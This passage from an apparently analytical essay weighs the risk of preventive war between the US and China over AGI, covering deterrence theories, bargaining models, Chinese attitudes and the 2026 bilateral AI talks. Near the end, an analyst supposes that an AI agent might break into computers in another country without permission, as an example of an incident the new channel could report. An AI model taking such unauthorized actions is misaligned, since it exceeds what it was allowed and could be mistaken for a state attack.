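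MAIM also depends on what the lagging state believes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that China will watch American projects closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore learn a good deal about an American project and still see no reason to stop it.

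Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also recommends better intelligence on AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and a society able to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

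Resilience avoids the commitment problem, because a state that can survive an attack need not rely on its rival's promises. But Mazarr's plan includes concealing and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it harder for each side to judge the other's progress. Hardening the sites without hiding them would protect them and obscure less. Verification would be difficult in any case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Kreps, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to mark military systems so that others can recognise them.

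### Why AGI might not win a war quickly

A state might launch a preventive attack because it fears that the first state with AGI could defeat its rivals with few losses. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts this. AGI might make better decisions than human commanders, but opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 required deception and a huge gamble, since the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have found the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

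AGI would also act faster than people, for example with drone swarms. Weisiger replies that each side in Ukraine has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and that any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other's main target. An army using AGI would constantly need replacement equipment, so factory output would limit what it could do. Victory in battle might not achieve a state's political aims either, since the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted.

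His argument about replacements is weakest in the scenario that would frighten a rival most. If the leader's income grew to many times its rival's, as in about half of Sytsma's runs, its factories would no longer limit it much. The case against a quick victory would then depend mostly on nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in his chapter for the same volume as Kreps, argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker could never test its plan in advance.

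In the bargaining model, the risk of war depends heavily on whether Fearon is right. The model earlier predicted no war between states that would destroy half or more of all future benefits by fighting, but it assumed that a later war would be as destructive as one now. If a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm the other state without loss to itself, the threatened state can expect only what its rival gives up beforehand. If that state values each period at 0.9 times the one before, it prefers war when its chance of winning now is above 20 percent, even though the war would destroy half of all future benefits. Only a war that destroyed nine-tenths or more would always deter it. "Winning" has little meaning in such a war, so the figures show only that fear of losing a nuclear deterrent could undo much of the restraint that nuclear weapons provide.

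If Fearon and Weisiger are right, that fear is mistaken. But leaders act on what they believe, as Gilpin said of the Spartans, and Mueller makes the same point about AGI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of war. This argument has become less convincing. They themselves quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins in AI wins, and in 2026 his government named its talks with China after superintelligence.

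### Is China dissatisfied?

Under Organski's theory, parity between China and the United States would be dangerous only if China resented the existing order. China has depended heavily on trade within that order for its growth, and it has a veto on the United Nations Security Council. Its clearest grievances are about specific issues, such as Taiwan, American alliances near its coast and limits on its access to advanced chips.

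AI policy shows the same mixture. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance. China is objecting to who makes the rules, but it still wants an existing institution to make them. The proposal could also be a way to dilute American influence, since the United States has one vote among many in the General Assembly. A public statement cannot show which motive matters more.

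Scholars' measures of dissatisfaction do not settle the matter either. CNAS describes China's nuclear build-up as rapid. That might count towards a commitment to change on Lemke and Werner's measure, but China's fear of losing its deterrent could explain the build-up equally well.

Organski's theory gives no clear prediction for a state that accepts most of the order and rejects part of it. In Powell's model, a state's general attitude to the order matters less than whether it could gain more by force than it already has, and China might come to think that it could over Taiwan. AI could also give China another reason to resent the order if the United States keeps its lead by denying China chips. CNAS recommends such denial when it says that American resources and technology should not aid China's AI development.

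Chinese leaders do not yet seem to fear permanent inferiority. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). Stokes, however, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If these analysts are right about Beijing, China, as the state that is behind, has little motive for a preventive attack for now. That motive could appear quickly if an American breakthrough changed Chinese expectations.

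### The talks of 2026

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on one point about AI, that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi and Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, shortly after the White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial" scale. At a summit in late September they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In November the Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

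The incident channel is most useful when neither side can tell what the other is doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without permission. A victim could easily mistake such a break-in for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning might prevent that mistake. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

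The channel does much less about a leader that is pulling away. Neither government has promised to limit how it would use a decisive lead, and Trump has said he does not want to share America's technology lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He also says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. That belief makes bargaining over limits harder, but it gives China less reason to attack out of despair.

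The talks are weak evidence that China is satisfied, because governments that disagree about nearly everything else can still want to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained rivals for almost thirty years afterwards. Concessions on chips would be better evidence of whether the leading state was willing to give China a larger share of the benefits. In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.
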